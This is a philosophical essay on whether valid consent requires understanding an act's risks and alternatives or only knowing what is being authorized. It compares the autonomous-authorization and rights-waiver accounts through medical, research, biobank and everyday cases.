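# Whether valid consent requires understanding the consequences or only what is being authorized

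## What consent does and what a consent-giver might have to understand

Consent is permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Surgery, medical research, sex, contracts and the loan of a car all depend on it. Almost everyone who writes about consent agrees that it fails if the person giving it is too ignorant of what they are agreeing to. They disagree about how much the person must understand. Some philosophers think the person must understand the consequences of the act, including its risks, and the alternatives to it. Others think the person only needs to know what they are authorizing.

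A doctor who draws blood from an unwilling patient commits battery, but if the patient has agreed, the same physical act wrongs nobody. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, use this case to show how narrow the change is. The patient's agreement is a waiver, which means giving up a particular right against a particular party for a particular act. Here the patient gives up the right not to have their skin pierced, but only by this doctor and for this procedure. A passing colleague may not draw the blood instead, and the doctor may not put the needle somewhere else or hug the patient.

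Consent is valid when it releases someone from a duty, so that an act that would have wronged the person consenting no longer does. Dougherty (2020) defines it this way in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, and calls the person who gives permission the consent-giver and the person who acts on it the consent-receiver. Millum and Bromwich define valid consent by the right that the consent-giver waives. The two definitions fit together, since a patient's right that the doctor not put a needle in their arm is the doctor's duty not to do so. Criminal lawyers often use the word "consent" only for valid consent, and would say that what philosophers call invalid consent is not consent at all.

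Consent is only one of the things that can make an act permissible. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives the example of taking someone's mug without asking because a life depends on it and the owner will barely be inconvenienced. So an act is not necessarily wrong because the consent to it was invalid. It lacks one justification, though in most medical cases that is the one the consent-receiver was relying on.

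Whether someone consented, whether the consent was valid, and whether the consent-receiver is to blame for relying on it are separate matters. In a case from Millum and Bromwich's *Informed Consent* (2021), a physician asks to draw a patient's blood, and the patient mishears, thinks the question is about traffic on the highway, and says yes. The patient has not consented to anything. In a case of Dougherty's, by contrast, a physician removes a man's prostate without mentioning that the operation will make him sterile, which he is unwilling to accept. The man did consent, and signed the form, but his consent was invalid and the physician wronged him.

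A doctor can act on invalid consent without being to blame. Millum and Bromwich describe a doctor whose patient is middle-aged and socially at ease, with nothing in his records to suggest a mental health problem. But the patient has early-onset Alzheimer's disease and cannot hold the relevant considerations in mind long enough to decide. If he agrees to a procedure with no real idea of what is going on, his consent is invalid, yet the doctor may be justified in going ahead.

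Philosophers describe this doctor's position differently. Millum and Bromwich say that she may act permissibly. Dougherty mentions an analogy with criminal law, where someone who causes harm through an unavoidable mistake has an excuse but has still committed a wrong. Either way, it matters whether the consent was valid, particularly when the parties can undo what they have done. Someone who gave away property on invalid consent has reason to ask for it back, even if the recipient is blameless.

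### Disclosure and understanding

The literature usually breaks informed consent into five elements: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself, which is the act of agreeing. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, thought there might be more agreement on this list than on any other topic in the field. Voluntariness rules out threats and manipulation, among other things, and competence is the ability to make the decision. Even when a competent adult agrees voluntarily, we can still ask how much the consent-receiver must have told them and how much of that they must have understood.

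Disclosure is what the consent-receiver tells the consent-giver, whether or not the consent-giver understands it. A person can also understand without disclosure. In Faden and Beauchamp's example, a physician who already knows about a procedure can give well-informed consent to undergoing it without being told anything. Millum and Bromwich add that a research participant must understand that signing the form counts as consenting, but researchers don't have to say so where everybody already knows it.

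Far more often, people hear the disclosure but do not understand it. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients who had enrolled in clinical trials after a formal consent process. Twenty-nine percent wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had already proved to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. About 64% failed to identify that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

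The main codes of research ethics require participants to understand the information they are given. The Nuremberg Code calls for "sufficient knowledge and comprehension". The guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences list 26 items that researchers must disclose, and require them to ensure that the participant has adequately understood the information. Millum and Bromwich call this the standard view, on which consent is invalid unless the consent-giver understands everything the consent-receiver must disclose. If the standard view is right, a good deal of medical research proceeds without valid consent.

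Few researchers have reacted as though they believed that. In one study that Millum and Bromwich describe, a panel of experts agreed on the facts people must understand to validly consent to giving samples to a biobank. The panel then saw data showing that a third of potential participants did not understand all of these facts, even after review and retesting. For several of these facts, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who had failed to understand them. It is unclear whether the experts had found a flaw in their own standard or were making allowances for a practice they wanted to keep. Hospitals tend to assume the problem away. According to *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent* (Bair, 2026), current institutional practice presumes that adequate disclosure produces understanding.

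Dougherty also cautions that a doctor's duty to disclose a fact does not settle whether consent given without it is valid. If the doctor withholds a fact that would not have changed the patient's decision, the patient can complain of negligence, because the doctor risked withholding something that mattered. But the patient cannot say that they consented because of the omission.

### Between knowing everything and knowing nothing

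Consent-givers must plausibly understand what they are consenting to, but if they had to know every truth about the act, valid consent would be impossible, because any act has indefinitely many true descriptions. Millum and Bromwich describe the blood draw as "doing something to someone's body", as the movement of a steel cylinder in a certain direction at a certain speed, and as a way of obtaining stem cells at the risk of bruising, pain and infection. Other true descriptions are at the molecular level, and doctor and patient may both be unable to follow them. With an experimental drug, nobody knows all the risks, since the trial exists to find them out.

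Dropping the requirement of understanding altogether also fails. Millum and Bromwich imagine a patient who does not realize that a blood "draw" involves a needle. He believes that his doctor is an amateur artist who wants to make an imaginative sketch of his bodily fluids, and he says yes. He has not permitted her to put a needle in his arm. If people could consent to an act while knowing nothing about it, we could not distinguish consenting to that act from consenting to another, or from doing something else entirely.

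Dougherty distinguishes two kinds of understanding that fall between these extremes. Description understanding is knowing in basic terms what act one is permitting. Patients have it if they know that the doctor will put a needle into a vein and take out some blood. The man who expected a sketch lacked it. Context understanding is knowing the act's purpose, risks and benefits, and similar facts about the alternatives.

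Dougherty imagines a refugee who has description understanding but no context understanding. The refugee is trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. A medic can pull the refugee out now, at a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. The medic could also prop up the structure with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. They share no language, so the medic uses gestures to convey the idea of moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up.

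The refugee knows what the medic proposes to do but doesn't know about the paralysis or the other options. The medic has explained everything that gestures can explain, so the problem isn't a failure of disclosure. Dougherty judges that the thumbs-up is not valid consent and that the medic must instead be guided by the refugee's best interests. Anyone who holds that description understanding is enough must reject that verdict or find another fault in the consent. Dougherty also thinks that refusal requires less understanding than consent, so a thumbs-down from the same refugee, knowing no more, could still make moving them harder to justify.

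In 2026 the UK Supreme Court considered whether adults who lack the mental capacity to decide about their care can validly consent to living in confinement. It held that they can, for the purposes of the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights, if they have a "de facto understanding" of their situation and express contentment with it. Nobody is to infer consent where there is serious doubt. Wells (2026), in *Contentment is not consent*, objects that consent is the exercise of a power and contentment is only a mood, so a person does not permit anything just by being happy where they live. The dispute is about competence as well as understanding, but the awareness the court accepted as sufficient is much less than context understanding.

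### Authority and wisdom

The authority of an approval is its power to make an act permissible, whether or not the act is wise or safe. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* forbids treating a person as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses the case of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Even if the doctors are certain that the transfusion would save the patient's life, they are not permitted to give it.

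Millum and Bromwich accept that people will probably need to know more to protect their interests, or to decide well by their own standards, than to give valid consent. Patients who barely listen may choose badly and still have given permission. Arguments based on the harms of ignorance show that a better-informed patient would be better off, but they need a further step to show that the less-informed patient's consent was invalid.

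A gap in expertise does not by itself change whose permission is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that patients will refuse treatments that reliable algorithms or large language models predict they would be glad to have had. Such a prediction is evidence that the treatment would be good for the patient, but under the ordinary requirement of informed consent it does not permit anyone to give the treatment. Similarly, when an AI system far more capable than its user draws up a plan, the quality of the plan does not determine whether the user's approval authorizes anyone to carry it out.

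### The rival answers

The most demanding answer requires both description understanding and context understanding. Its defenders, including Faden and Beauchamp, take consent to be an autonomous authorization, and think that nobody can autonomously authorize an act without understanding its risks and alternatives. For them, this understanding can come from any source. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, as Dougherty reads them, base a similar requirement on communication. They hold that the consent-receiver must disclose the context and the consent-giver must understand that disclosure.

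Millum and Bromwich, who treat consent as the waiver of particular rights, require much less understanding. In their view, the consent-giver must know that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to permit. Risks and purposes must be properly disclosed, but the consent-giver need not understand them for the consent to be valid.

Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer focus instead on how the consent-receiver behaves. In Bolinger's summary of their account of consent as a fair transaction, the consent-receiver may go ahead if they treat the other person fairly and respond reasonably to what they reasonably believe is that person's consent. This can be true even if the other person has not, strictly speaking, consented. Their account and Millum and Bromwich's are both transactional because they base the permission on what passes between the parties, not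 on full understanding.

Dougherty thinks each of the established views is too simple. Dougherty argues that valid consent requires both disclosure and context understanding, for different reasons, and that neither requirement includes the other. Dougherty is less sure that it requires description understanding, because people seem able to consent to a surprise.

*When understanding fails* (Pinto 2025) also rejects the idea that a good opportunity to learn is enough for valid consent. Its examples come from COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which participants who received a placebo could not take a real vaccine without spoiling the trial. Pinto argues that participants had to understand features like this one because these features broke with the norms of familiar medical practice.

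According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, another group of philosophers proposes that consent can remain valid when patients know their understanding is poor and choose the treatment anyway.

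## Consent as an autonomous authorization

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp treat informed consent as the act by which a patient or research subject authorizes a professional to do something. The person must act intentionally, with substantial understanding, and substantially free from control by others. Someone who meets these conditions but refuses authorization has given an informed refusal.

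Consent differs from other autonomous acts because it authorizes someone to do something. A person can choose a lunch intentionally, freely and with a good idea of what is in it without giving anybody permission to do anything.

It also separates consent from assent, which is going along with what someone else proposes. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a patient, John, who accepts a treatment plan only because his doctor has ordered it. They compare him to a child who submits to a spanking by the school principal. Neither the child nor John has given permission. Jon Waltz and T. W. Scheuneman's influential earlier definition required awareness and assent in the absence of duress. John could satisfy it as long as he knew the risks and nobody had threatened him.

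On this theory, people authorize someone when they use whatever right, power or control they have in the situation to give that person the right to act. Patients must know that they are doing this, and that they are taking on some responsibility for the result. Faden and Beauchamp argue that it makes no difference where a proposal comes from, provided that the patient authorizes it autonomously. They disagree here with Jay Katz, a physician and law professor, and with a US presidential commission, both of which tended to equate informed consent with shared decision-making between doctor and patient.

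Few American doctors seem to have thought of consent as authorization. When pollsters asked doctors in 1982 what informed consent meant to them, only 26% mentioned the patient's permission, consent or agreement. In *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) infer that most doctors thought of informed consent mainly as giving the patient information.

### Autonomous consent and effective consent

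In an example from Faden and Beauchamp, Carol and Martie are 19-year-old identical twins. Martie has only one kidney, and after a car accident she desperately needs a transplant. Carol has expected for years that she would have to decide whether to give Martie a kidney. She discusses the decision at length with the transplant team and with friends, and agrees. Their parents, who were in Nepal at the time, are furious that nobody consulted them. Under state law, nobody under 21 can legally consent to surgery, so the parents sue the hospital and the transplant team for operating on a minor without authorization.

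Faden and Beauchamp say that Carol gave informed consent in one sense but not in another. She autonomously authorized the operation, but she did not give what they call effective consent, which is consent that satisfies the relevant institution's rules. Those rules might set a minimum age, as they did for Carol, or require a witness or a one-day wait.

People can also give effective consent without authorizing anything autonomously. Under a North Carolina statute that Faden and Beauchamp describe, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information in it, even if the patient had not. It could be valid even if nobody had informed the patient, so long as a reasonable person would have agreed.

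Faden and Beauchamp think it is misleading to call effective consent "valid", and Carol's case suggests why. If valid consent is consent that releases someone from a duty, Carol seems to have released the surgeons from their duty to her not to take her kidney. They may have broken the law, but it is hard to see how they wronged Carol.

Institutions still need rules, since a hospital cannot examine the mind of everyone who signs a form. Faden and Beauchamp take it as an axiom that these rules should be judged by the standard of autonomous authorization. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorizations, turns away fewer people like Carol, and accepts fewer signatures from people who have not authorized anything. They see no rational way to set the percentage of consents that must be autonomous for the rules to be acceptable. They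 also let policymakers weigh the effects on patients' welfare and medical research, though anyone who departs far from the standard has the burden of justifying it. So a hospital might be justified in following rules that sometimes lead it to act on consent that is not autonomous.

### What substantial understanding covers

Beauchamp and Faden explicitly deny that informed consent requires patients to understand everything that might happen to them. If it took "full disclosure and complete understanding", they write, nobody could obtain it. They think it equally wrong to count any signed form as informed consent, because the term would then lose its moral significance.

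In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) divide substantial understanding into understanding that one is authorizing and understanding what one is authorizing. A patient may not realize that he is authorizing anything, even if he could pass an examination on his treatment. A patient who thought that having his blood drawn meant his doctor would sketch it did not know what he was authorizing.

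Understanding what one is authorizing requires more than a basic description of the act, but it doesn't require knowing every risk. In their 1995 article, Beauchamp and Faden require patients to understand only material risks and benefits. They define material risks as those a reasonable patient needs to understand to decide among the alternatives. This is a form of context understanding. Beauchamp and Faden say critics misread the requirement when they object that some procedures have too many risks to explain in a reasonable time.

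The theory also does not require people to foresee how things will turn out. In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress (2013) say that an intentional act must match the person's own conception of what they are doing, although the outcome may not be the one they planned. If an operation goes wrong in a way no one could have predicted, the patient still authorized that operation. The case is different if the doctor knew of a serious risk and the patient did not, because the patient then lacked a material fact when deciding.

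The requirement is also weaker than what Millum and Bromwich call the standard view, on which people must understand everything the consent-receiver has to disclose. Regulations can require researchers to disclose facts that make no difference to the decision. *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research* (Dickert, Eyal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of US regulations that require researchers to explain how far they will keep records confidential. Where the whole research team is local and there is essentially no risk to confidentiality, the explanation may have no ethical point. A participant who missed it could still autonomously authorize the research.

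It is unclear whose concerns make a fact material. Suppose an operation carries a small risk of numbness in one fingertip. A reasonable patient might ignore the risk, but a concert pianist might refuse the operation because of it. Taken literally, the 1995 definition does not require the pianist to understand this risk, which is odd in a theory about people governing their own lives. The 1986 book discusses both a subjective standard of understanding and an objective one based on core disclosures, but the objective standard alone would not require the pianist to understand the risk either.

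The word "substantial" also leaves open how much understanding is enough. Beauchamp and Childress say that understanding comes in degrees, and they admit that the line between enough and too little may look arbitrary. They would set it according to the kind of decision, so it could differ between surgery and choosing a university. That is sensible, but it means that two people who accept the theory can disagree about whether a particular patient understood enough.

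They can also disagree about what it means to understand a risk. *Misaligned hope and conviction in health care* describes a "thin" view on which patients need only grasp certain facts, such as the probability that a treatment will work. On this view, a patient who can repeat that a treatment fails in half of cases understands the risk, even if they never seriously consider that it might fail for them.

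### The argument from autonomy

The four conditions define a concept. They do not show that a patient who agrees without enough understanding has failed to release the doctor from a duty. For that we need a moral argument, and its usual basis is the principle of respect for autonomy. Beauchamp (2017), in *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*, says that this principle both demands and justifies the obligation to obtain informed consent. Spelled out for surgery, the argument might go like this:

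1. Doctors must respect their patients' autonomous decisions about what happens to their own bodies.
2. Doctors who operate on competent patients respect those decisions only if the patients have autonomously authorized the surgery.
3. Patients cannot autonomously authorize surgery that they do not substantially understand.
4. So a competent patient who agrees to surgery without substantially understanding it has not given the permission that the doctor needs.

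Autonomous authorization requires understanding by definition. The claim that a doctor always needs an autonomous authorization is easier to dispute. Perhaps we can respect people's autonomy by giving them a fair chance to understand and then accepting their answer, whether or not they used that chance.

Someone might also ask why autonomy deserves this much respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the answer that governing ourselves is good for us. That is often true, but a patient can lose their health or life if we insist that a single decision be fully autonomous, and this loss usually matters more to their well-being than a slight loss of autonomy. Other writers follow Kant and say that we must respect autonomy whether or not it benefits anyone. But Kant asked whether people could rationally consent to how others treat them, whereas the consent requirement is that they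 actually consent. Defenders can instead treat the need for autonomous authorization as basic, but then it has to be judged by whether it gives the right results in particular cases.

### What autonomy gives a right to

A patient waiting for a transplant may autonomously decide to have the next available organ rather than wait their turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this decision gives the patient no right to the organ, although few decisions could affect their health more. Defenders can reply that patients have a right to decide only certain matters, which do not include other people's places on a waiting list. The encyclopedia notes a possible problem with this reply. If we must first know which matters are the patient's to decide, then the patient's right over those matters may already explain why the doctor needs consent, and autonomy may add nothing to that explanation.

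Faden and Beauchamp partly anticipate this objection. They say that authorizers use whatever right or power they already have, and the patient on the waiting list has no right to the organ. But the theory then depends on an account of people's rights over their bodies that the four conditions do not supply.

Other examples in the encyclopedia also suggest that rights over the body partly explain why acting without consent is wrong. In one, a surgeon takes advantage of a patient's anesthesia to experiment on them. This is a gross violation, even though the unconscious patient was not doing anything the surgeon could have interfered with. Examining a man's testicles for cancer without his consent is also much worse than looking at a mole on his cheek from across the desk, though the two affect his ability to act on his plans similarly. A defender of the autonomy view could say that autonomy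 includes having the final say over one's body, even while unconscious. Even then, we need to know what people have the final say over before we can tell whether someone has violated their autonomy.

Another objection is that overriding someone's decision can leave them more autonomous. The philosopher David Velleman has argued that the option of voluntary euthanasia can expose patients to pressure from their families, and that some would be freer without it. So a doctor could conceivably increase a patient's autonomy by forcibly injecting an antidote. The principle of respect for autonomy need not permit this. Beauchamp and Childress describe such respect as acknowledging people's right to make choices and act on their own values, and we can owe people that without having to maximize their autonomy.

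### Ignorant refusals and careless patients

Suppose a patient refuses a safe operation that would prevent a moderate disability. The patient is refusing because of a simple mistake about the medical facts, and there is no time to correct it. Under the autonomous authorization theory, this is not an informed refusal, because the patient does not understand what they are refusing. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, current practice forbids doctors to restrain the patient and operate. If the refusal is not autonomous, respect for autonomous decisions cannot explain this prohibition.

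Beauchamp and Childress make this objection harder to answer. They say that obligations to respect autonomy do not extend to people who cannot act autonomously enough, for example because of ignorance, and cannot be helped to do so. The patient whose mistake nobody has time to correct seems to fit that description.

Some philosophers accept the consequence. In somewhat similar cases, Julian Savulescu and Joel Feinberg have argued that it can be legitimate to override a choice that is not rational or not sufficiently voluntary. David Enoch's work suggests another answer, that autonomy means sovereignty over a certain domain, where a person has the final say even when badly informed. The encyclopedia's objection is that we could not then use autonomy to explain what belongs in the domain.

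Dickert and colleagues give defenders a better answer by distinguishing control over whether one takes part in research from authorizing it. Researchers usually accept a refusal without asking for reasons or testing whether the person understands the study. Young children can also control whether they take part, though they cannot authorize it. Similarly, the patient's mistake about the operation does not turn a refusal into an authorization. If the doctors had a duty not to cut the patient open, they still have it. Faden and Beauchamp's definition of consent can therefore survive the objection if something other than respect for autonomous decisions explains that duty.

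Other patients lack understanding through their own neglect. Suppose a doctor offers a simple explanation of a treatment and its alternatives, and the patient could follow it but does not try. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether we can blame the doctor if the patient then agrees without understanding. In many areas of life, what seems to matter is having the opportunity to choose well, and this patient had it.

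One reply is that, because autonomy matters, a doctor or researcher who notices the misunderstanding has reason to explain again or, in the researcher's case, to recruit someone else. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the consent is valid if the second explanation also fails. Another reply is that a real opportunity to decide autonomously is enough to give the patient autonomy over the matter. This protects the doctor who did everything right, but it abandons Faden and Beauchamp's condition that the patient must understand, not merely have the chance to.

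Beauchamp's later defence of the theory does not resolve this. He was answering Dickert and colleagues, who argue that focusing only on autonomy is too narrow and list seven functions of consent, including transparency and public trust. Patients having a heart attack can hardly make a fully informed decision about joining a trial while doctors prepare them for an emergency procedure, but asking them may still serve some of those functions. Beauchamp replies that the core of the theory defines informed consent and justifies requiring it, rather than describing its functions. He welcomes the list and adds that several of its items arguably protect autonomy.

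This is a good answer to the charge of narrowness, but the two sides still seem to differ about the careless patient. Dickert and colleagues say that a person who is sufficiently informed "or has had a fair opportunity to be informed" can authorize research. Beauchamp still lists understanding itself among the elements of informed consent.

### Authorizing someone else's discretion

Faden and Beauchamp say that a person can authorize a carefully defined procedure or, more broadly, authorize someone else to act within general guidelines. They think that in uncommon cases a patient could autonomously authorize a doctor to make all treatment decisions. That patient would have given informed consent to the arrangement, perhaps while knowing very little about the treatments that followed.

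Beauchamp and Childress also think that people can autonomously leave decisions to others. They discuss a survey of 800 people aged 65 or over, in which only 28% of Korean Americans and 41% of Mexican Americans believed that patients should make decisions about life support. Many preferred that the family decide. Beauchamp and Childress regard this as compatible with autonomy, because patients have a right to choose but no duty to, and they can exercise that right by delegating the decision.

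The definition of material risks suggests what such patients must understand. They are deciding whether to let someone else decide, so they need to know who that will be, what that person may and may not do, and what would happen if they made the decision themselves. They would also need some idea of the worst option that person might choose. A patient who puts a doctor in charge of all treatment without realizing that this could include amputating a leg has not understood the arrangement. But if they do realize this, they need not know in advance whether the doctor will amputate, or be able to follow the doctor's reasons.

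The danger is that a doctor could excuse almost any failure of understanding by saying that the patient had delegated the decision. Beauchamp and Childress say that when a capable adult signs a consent form without reading it, the signature may, depending on the context, express trust in the doctor and autonomously authorize the doctor to proceed, but it does not autonomously authorize the procedure. Requiring consent to be intentional gives some protection against this danger, because patients who sign only to get the paperwork out of the way have not delegated the choice, though those who sign because they trust the doctor to choose may have.

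Even patients who give general permission may not expect everything others later do under it. Many teaching hospitals have allowed medical students to practice pelvic examinations on women under anesthesia for surgery. Some program directors defended this by citing the general consent that patients give on admission, which typically allows students to take part in their care but does not say in which procedures. Some women readily agree to these examinations, and others consider them a violation of their dignity and privacy. Beauchamp and Childress call it debatable whether general consent is enough, and think that asking for specific consent is ethically preferable. Faden and Beauchamp's theory seems to support a stronger objection to relying on general consent, at least for women who did not know that such examinations took place.

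Biobanks, which store tissue and data for later research, routinely ask donors for broad permission because nobody yet knows what the research will be. American researchers who wanted to use identifiable samples once had to obtain consent for each study or ask a review board to waive the requirement. Maloy and Bass (2020), in *Understanding Broad Consent*, explain that revised federal rules, in effect since January 2019, also let donors give broad consent to the storage, maintenance and later research use of identifiable samples and information, although this option has limited application.

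*Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* defines blanket consent as a single consent to unrestricted future uses. Broad consent adds restrictions, such as review by an ethics board and limits on risk. Critics still doubt that broad consent respects donors' autonomy, since donors who know nothing about the particular studies may be unable to decide in line with their own values.

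*Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* sets out a reply in which donors consent to a system of governance, and only indirectly to the research. They agree to an outline of its aims, and a committee that should include participants oversees the researchers. A donor who has thought about whether to trust such a system can autonomously decide to enter it.

This reply fits Faden and Beauchamp's theory fairly well, because it describes something that donors can understand when they sign. It also makes the limits on the biobank part of what donors need to understand. In *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach*, everyone interviewed about Malaysian biobanks said that the biobanks used broad consent, but they described something closer to blanket consent. A donor who made the same mistake would have misunderstood what they were authorizing, even if they knew exactly how the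 biobank would store the sample.

Donors must also understand whom the discretion is meant to benefit. A patient who leaves treatment decisions to a doctor can usually expect the doctor to choose with that patient's health in mind. Researchers who use stored tissue, by contrast, are trying to learn something that may help other people. Donors need not know which studies the biobank will approve, but they should know that it could approve some they would object to.

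## Consent as the waiver of particular rights

Faden and Beauchamp need an account of people's rights over their bodies but do not give one. Millum and Bromwich begin with those rights. They determine what people must understand by asking what someone has to know to waive a right against a particular act.

Their three conditions are that consent-givers know that they are consenting, how to consent or refuse, and what they are being asked to permit. Someone who does not know that they are consenting, like the patient who thought his doctor was asking about traffic, is not consenting. People must also know how to consent, for example by signing a particular line in front of a witness. Otherwise they might sign for some other reason, and we could not say that they had consented intentionally.

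It is harder to say what someone must know about the act itself, because every act has many true descriptions. Millum and Bromwich choose among them by asking what consent is for. In their view, its purpose is to change what one person may do to another, so the person consenting must understand that change but need not understand anything else about the act.

In Millum and Bromwich's 2021 article, Shannon asks Yusef if she may kiss him, and he says yes. For his consent to be valid, he needs to understand that he is permitting Shannon to press her lips against him. Neither has said where or when, but in most settings both would understand her to mean his mouth, cheeks or neck, within the next few moments. If she wants to kiss him tomorrow, she will have to ask again. Similarly, a nurse who took two full pints of blood and defended it by saying that the patient had agreed to a blood draw would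 be deliberately misreading the agreement.

Treating consent as the waiver of particular rights explains how people can consent to things they have never experienced. In the case that Millum and Bromwich call First Sex, Ezra, a virgin, wants to have sex with Daria. She asks whether he is sure, and he says "Definitely", but afterwards he wonders what all the fuss is about. He did not know what sex would be like, yet his consent seems valid. The right he waived concerned how and where Daria could touch him, and he fully understood that.

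A person can validly consent to an act without believing that it will happen. Dougherty imagines a nurse who tells a patient that the doctor will pass a tube down their throat and remove some cells from the stomach lining. The patient is sure that the nurse is confused and that the doctor only wants to take photographs, but agrees to either procedure to save time. The patient has validly consented to the removal of the cells. It is enough that they can conceive of that procedure and say that they permit it, though Dougherty doubts that people who consent to a surprise can do even this.

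### Big Needle

Some misunderstandings are less obvious. In the case that Millum and Bromwich call Big Needle, Dr. Al-Bishi wants to take a small sample of muscle from Vincent's arm. The consent form accurately describes the needle, and she offers to show him the equipment, but he does not look. He imagines the slim needle used to draw blood. She is going to use a gun needle, which is so wide that he would refuse if he knew. She asks whether she may insert a needle into his arm, and he agrees. He is squeamish and looks away, so he discovers his mistake only when the needle goes in.

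Dr. Al-Bishi had no reason to suspect the mistake, so she probably did nothing wrong. But whether Vincent's consent was valid depends on whether they both understood her question the same way.

Vincent and the doctor were not picturing the same needle, but shared understanding cannot require that. If Freya texts Massimo that she is waiting outside in her car, she has told him where she is even if he expects a red Corvette and finds a white Mini. It is also not enough that Vincent and the doctor would apply the word "needle" to the same things. Vincent would agree that a gramophone needle is a needle, but he has not permitted anyone to put one in his arm.

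Millum and Bromwich use the philosopher H. P. Grice's account of how people convey more than their words literally mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to cooperate, and so is being relevant and giving as much information as the conversation needs. When a doctor who is about to perform a biopsy asks Vincent about a needle, he takes her to mean a medical needle, because she would be very uncooperative if she meant a gramophone needle.

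A speaker may still fail to convey what she intends. Suppose Dr. Al-Bishi has been calming Vincent by showing him her embroidery, and then asks to insert a needle. He may think she means the sewing needle. Following the philosopher Jennifer Saul, Millum and Bromwich hold that a speaker communicates only what she tries to convey and her listener also takes her to mean. A permission therefore covers only what she meant and he also understood her to mean.

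We can read Big Needle in three ways. In the first, Dr. Al-Bishi means a gun needle and Vincent takes her to mean any kind of medical needle. A gun needle is a medical needle, so he has permitted her to use it, even though he was picturing something much smaller. In the second, she means any kind of medical needle and he takes her to mean a hypodermic needle, so he has permitted her to use a hypodermic needle but not a gun needle. In the third, she means a gun needle and he takes her to mean a hypodermic needle, so they have failed to communicate and he has not validly consented to any needle.

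Vincent may never have heard of gun needles, but he can still permit the doctor to use one if he takes her question to be about medical needles in general. Millum and Bromwich imagine the gun needle lying on a tray next to him. If she asked him whether the medical needle was on the tray, he could look, be shocked at its size, and correctly answer yes.

It may be hard to tell which reading fits a real patient. Millum and Bromwich accept that we sometimes have to ask further questions to find out whether two people understood each other, but Vincent himself might not know the answer. Most people who agree to "a needle" have probably not considered whether the request covers all medical needles or only the kind they are used to. If Vincent had no view on this, it is unclear what he permitted.

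This account also implies that nobody can consent without communicating. Some philosophers, including Larry Alexander and Heidi Hurd, think instead that consent is a state of mind. Millum and Bromwich object with the case of a friend who asks to borrow your car and offers to play your favorite card game in return. You say you will think about it, but the friend can tell you are going to agree and takes the car. You would be outraged, and Millum and Bromwich think the mental view cannot explain why. Its defenders could reply that you had not made up your mind yet, so you were not in the state that counts as consent.

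### Ignorance of the risks

In the case of Misconceived Consent, Miguel has stage IV lung cancer and has nearly run out of treatments. His oncologist, Dr. Llewellyn, tells him about an early trial of an experimental vaccine. She gives him a form that explains the study's purpose, procedures, risks, benefits and alternatives, talks him through the main points, and gives him time to ask questions. He happily agrees. A week later, after the first injection, she asks if he is worried about the risks. He is surprised to hear of any. He is sure that the vaccine is safe, because she is a doctor.

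Miguel knew that he was letting Dr. Llewellyn inject him with an experimental vaccine. On Millum and Bromwich's account, that is enough understanding for valid consent. They argue that we can separate what an act is from its risks and purpose. Someone who knows that a researcher wants to give them an injection can still ask what the risks are or why she wants to give it. People also permit things without knowing the purpose, as when someone lends a car for an hour without asking why the other person needs it.

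But an act and its consequences are not always easy to separate. Tom Walker, whose view Dougherty groups with theirs, thinks that patients must understand what the doctor will do under any description that would make it wrong to do without specific consent. Removing a man's prostate may make him sterile, and plausibly nobody may sterilize him without his specific consent. If so, he must understand that the operation will sterilize him, even though sterility is a consequence of the operation.

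Someone could extend this argument to serious risks. We plausibly have a right that others not expose us to a large risk of death, and people who consent to a procedure they think is safe do not seem to have waived that right. Millum and Bromwich could reply that a patient waives only the right to keep needles and drugs out of their body, and that the risk comes with what the patient has permitted. This reply is more convincing for a risk of bruising than for a one-in-three risk of death.

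Millum and Bromwich mainly argue that those who think valid consent requires more understanding cannot explain why. On the interests view, people must understand every fact about the act that bears on their interests. On the inducements view, which Millum and Bromwich attribute to Faden and Beauchamp, people must understand every fact that would incline them to agree or refuse. Millum and Bromwich test both views on variations of Miguel's case, in which he understands everything Dr. Llewellyn tells him.

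In Unknown Risk, the injection has risks A, B, C and D, but nobody has discovered C or D. Dr. Llewellyn tells Miguel about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks. Miguel agrees to the injection. His consent seems valid, although C and D affect his interests and knowing about them might have changed his mind. If ignorance of such facts made consent invalid, nobody could validly consent to an experimental drug.

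Defenders of these views could require Miguel to understand only the relevant facts that Dr. Llewellyn knows. They would then get the right answer in Undisclosed Known Risk, where she knows about C but does not mention it, and Miguel's consent seems invalid. But he understands exactly as much as he did in Unknown Risk, and he is no less able to protect his interests or act on his preferences. It is therefore hard to see how his lack of understanding could explain why his consent is valid in only one of the two cases. Bromwich and Millum (2013) write in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* that whether participants know what they are consenting to depends on their own minds and on what they are consenting to. The researcher's knowledge should make no difference to whether participants know this.

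In Unusual Preferences, the lead researcher has a bushy beard. Beards make Miguel extremely anxious, and he would have refused to join the study if he had known about this one. Dr. Llewellyn knows about the beard, but it does not occur to her that it might matter. Miguel's consent still seems valid. Defenders of the inducements view could say that he must understand only the facts she has reason to think would affect his decision. Millum and Bromwich object that this adjusts the view to suit the case without explaining why her reasons should determine what he must understand.
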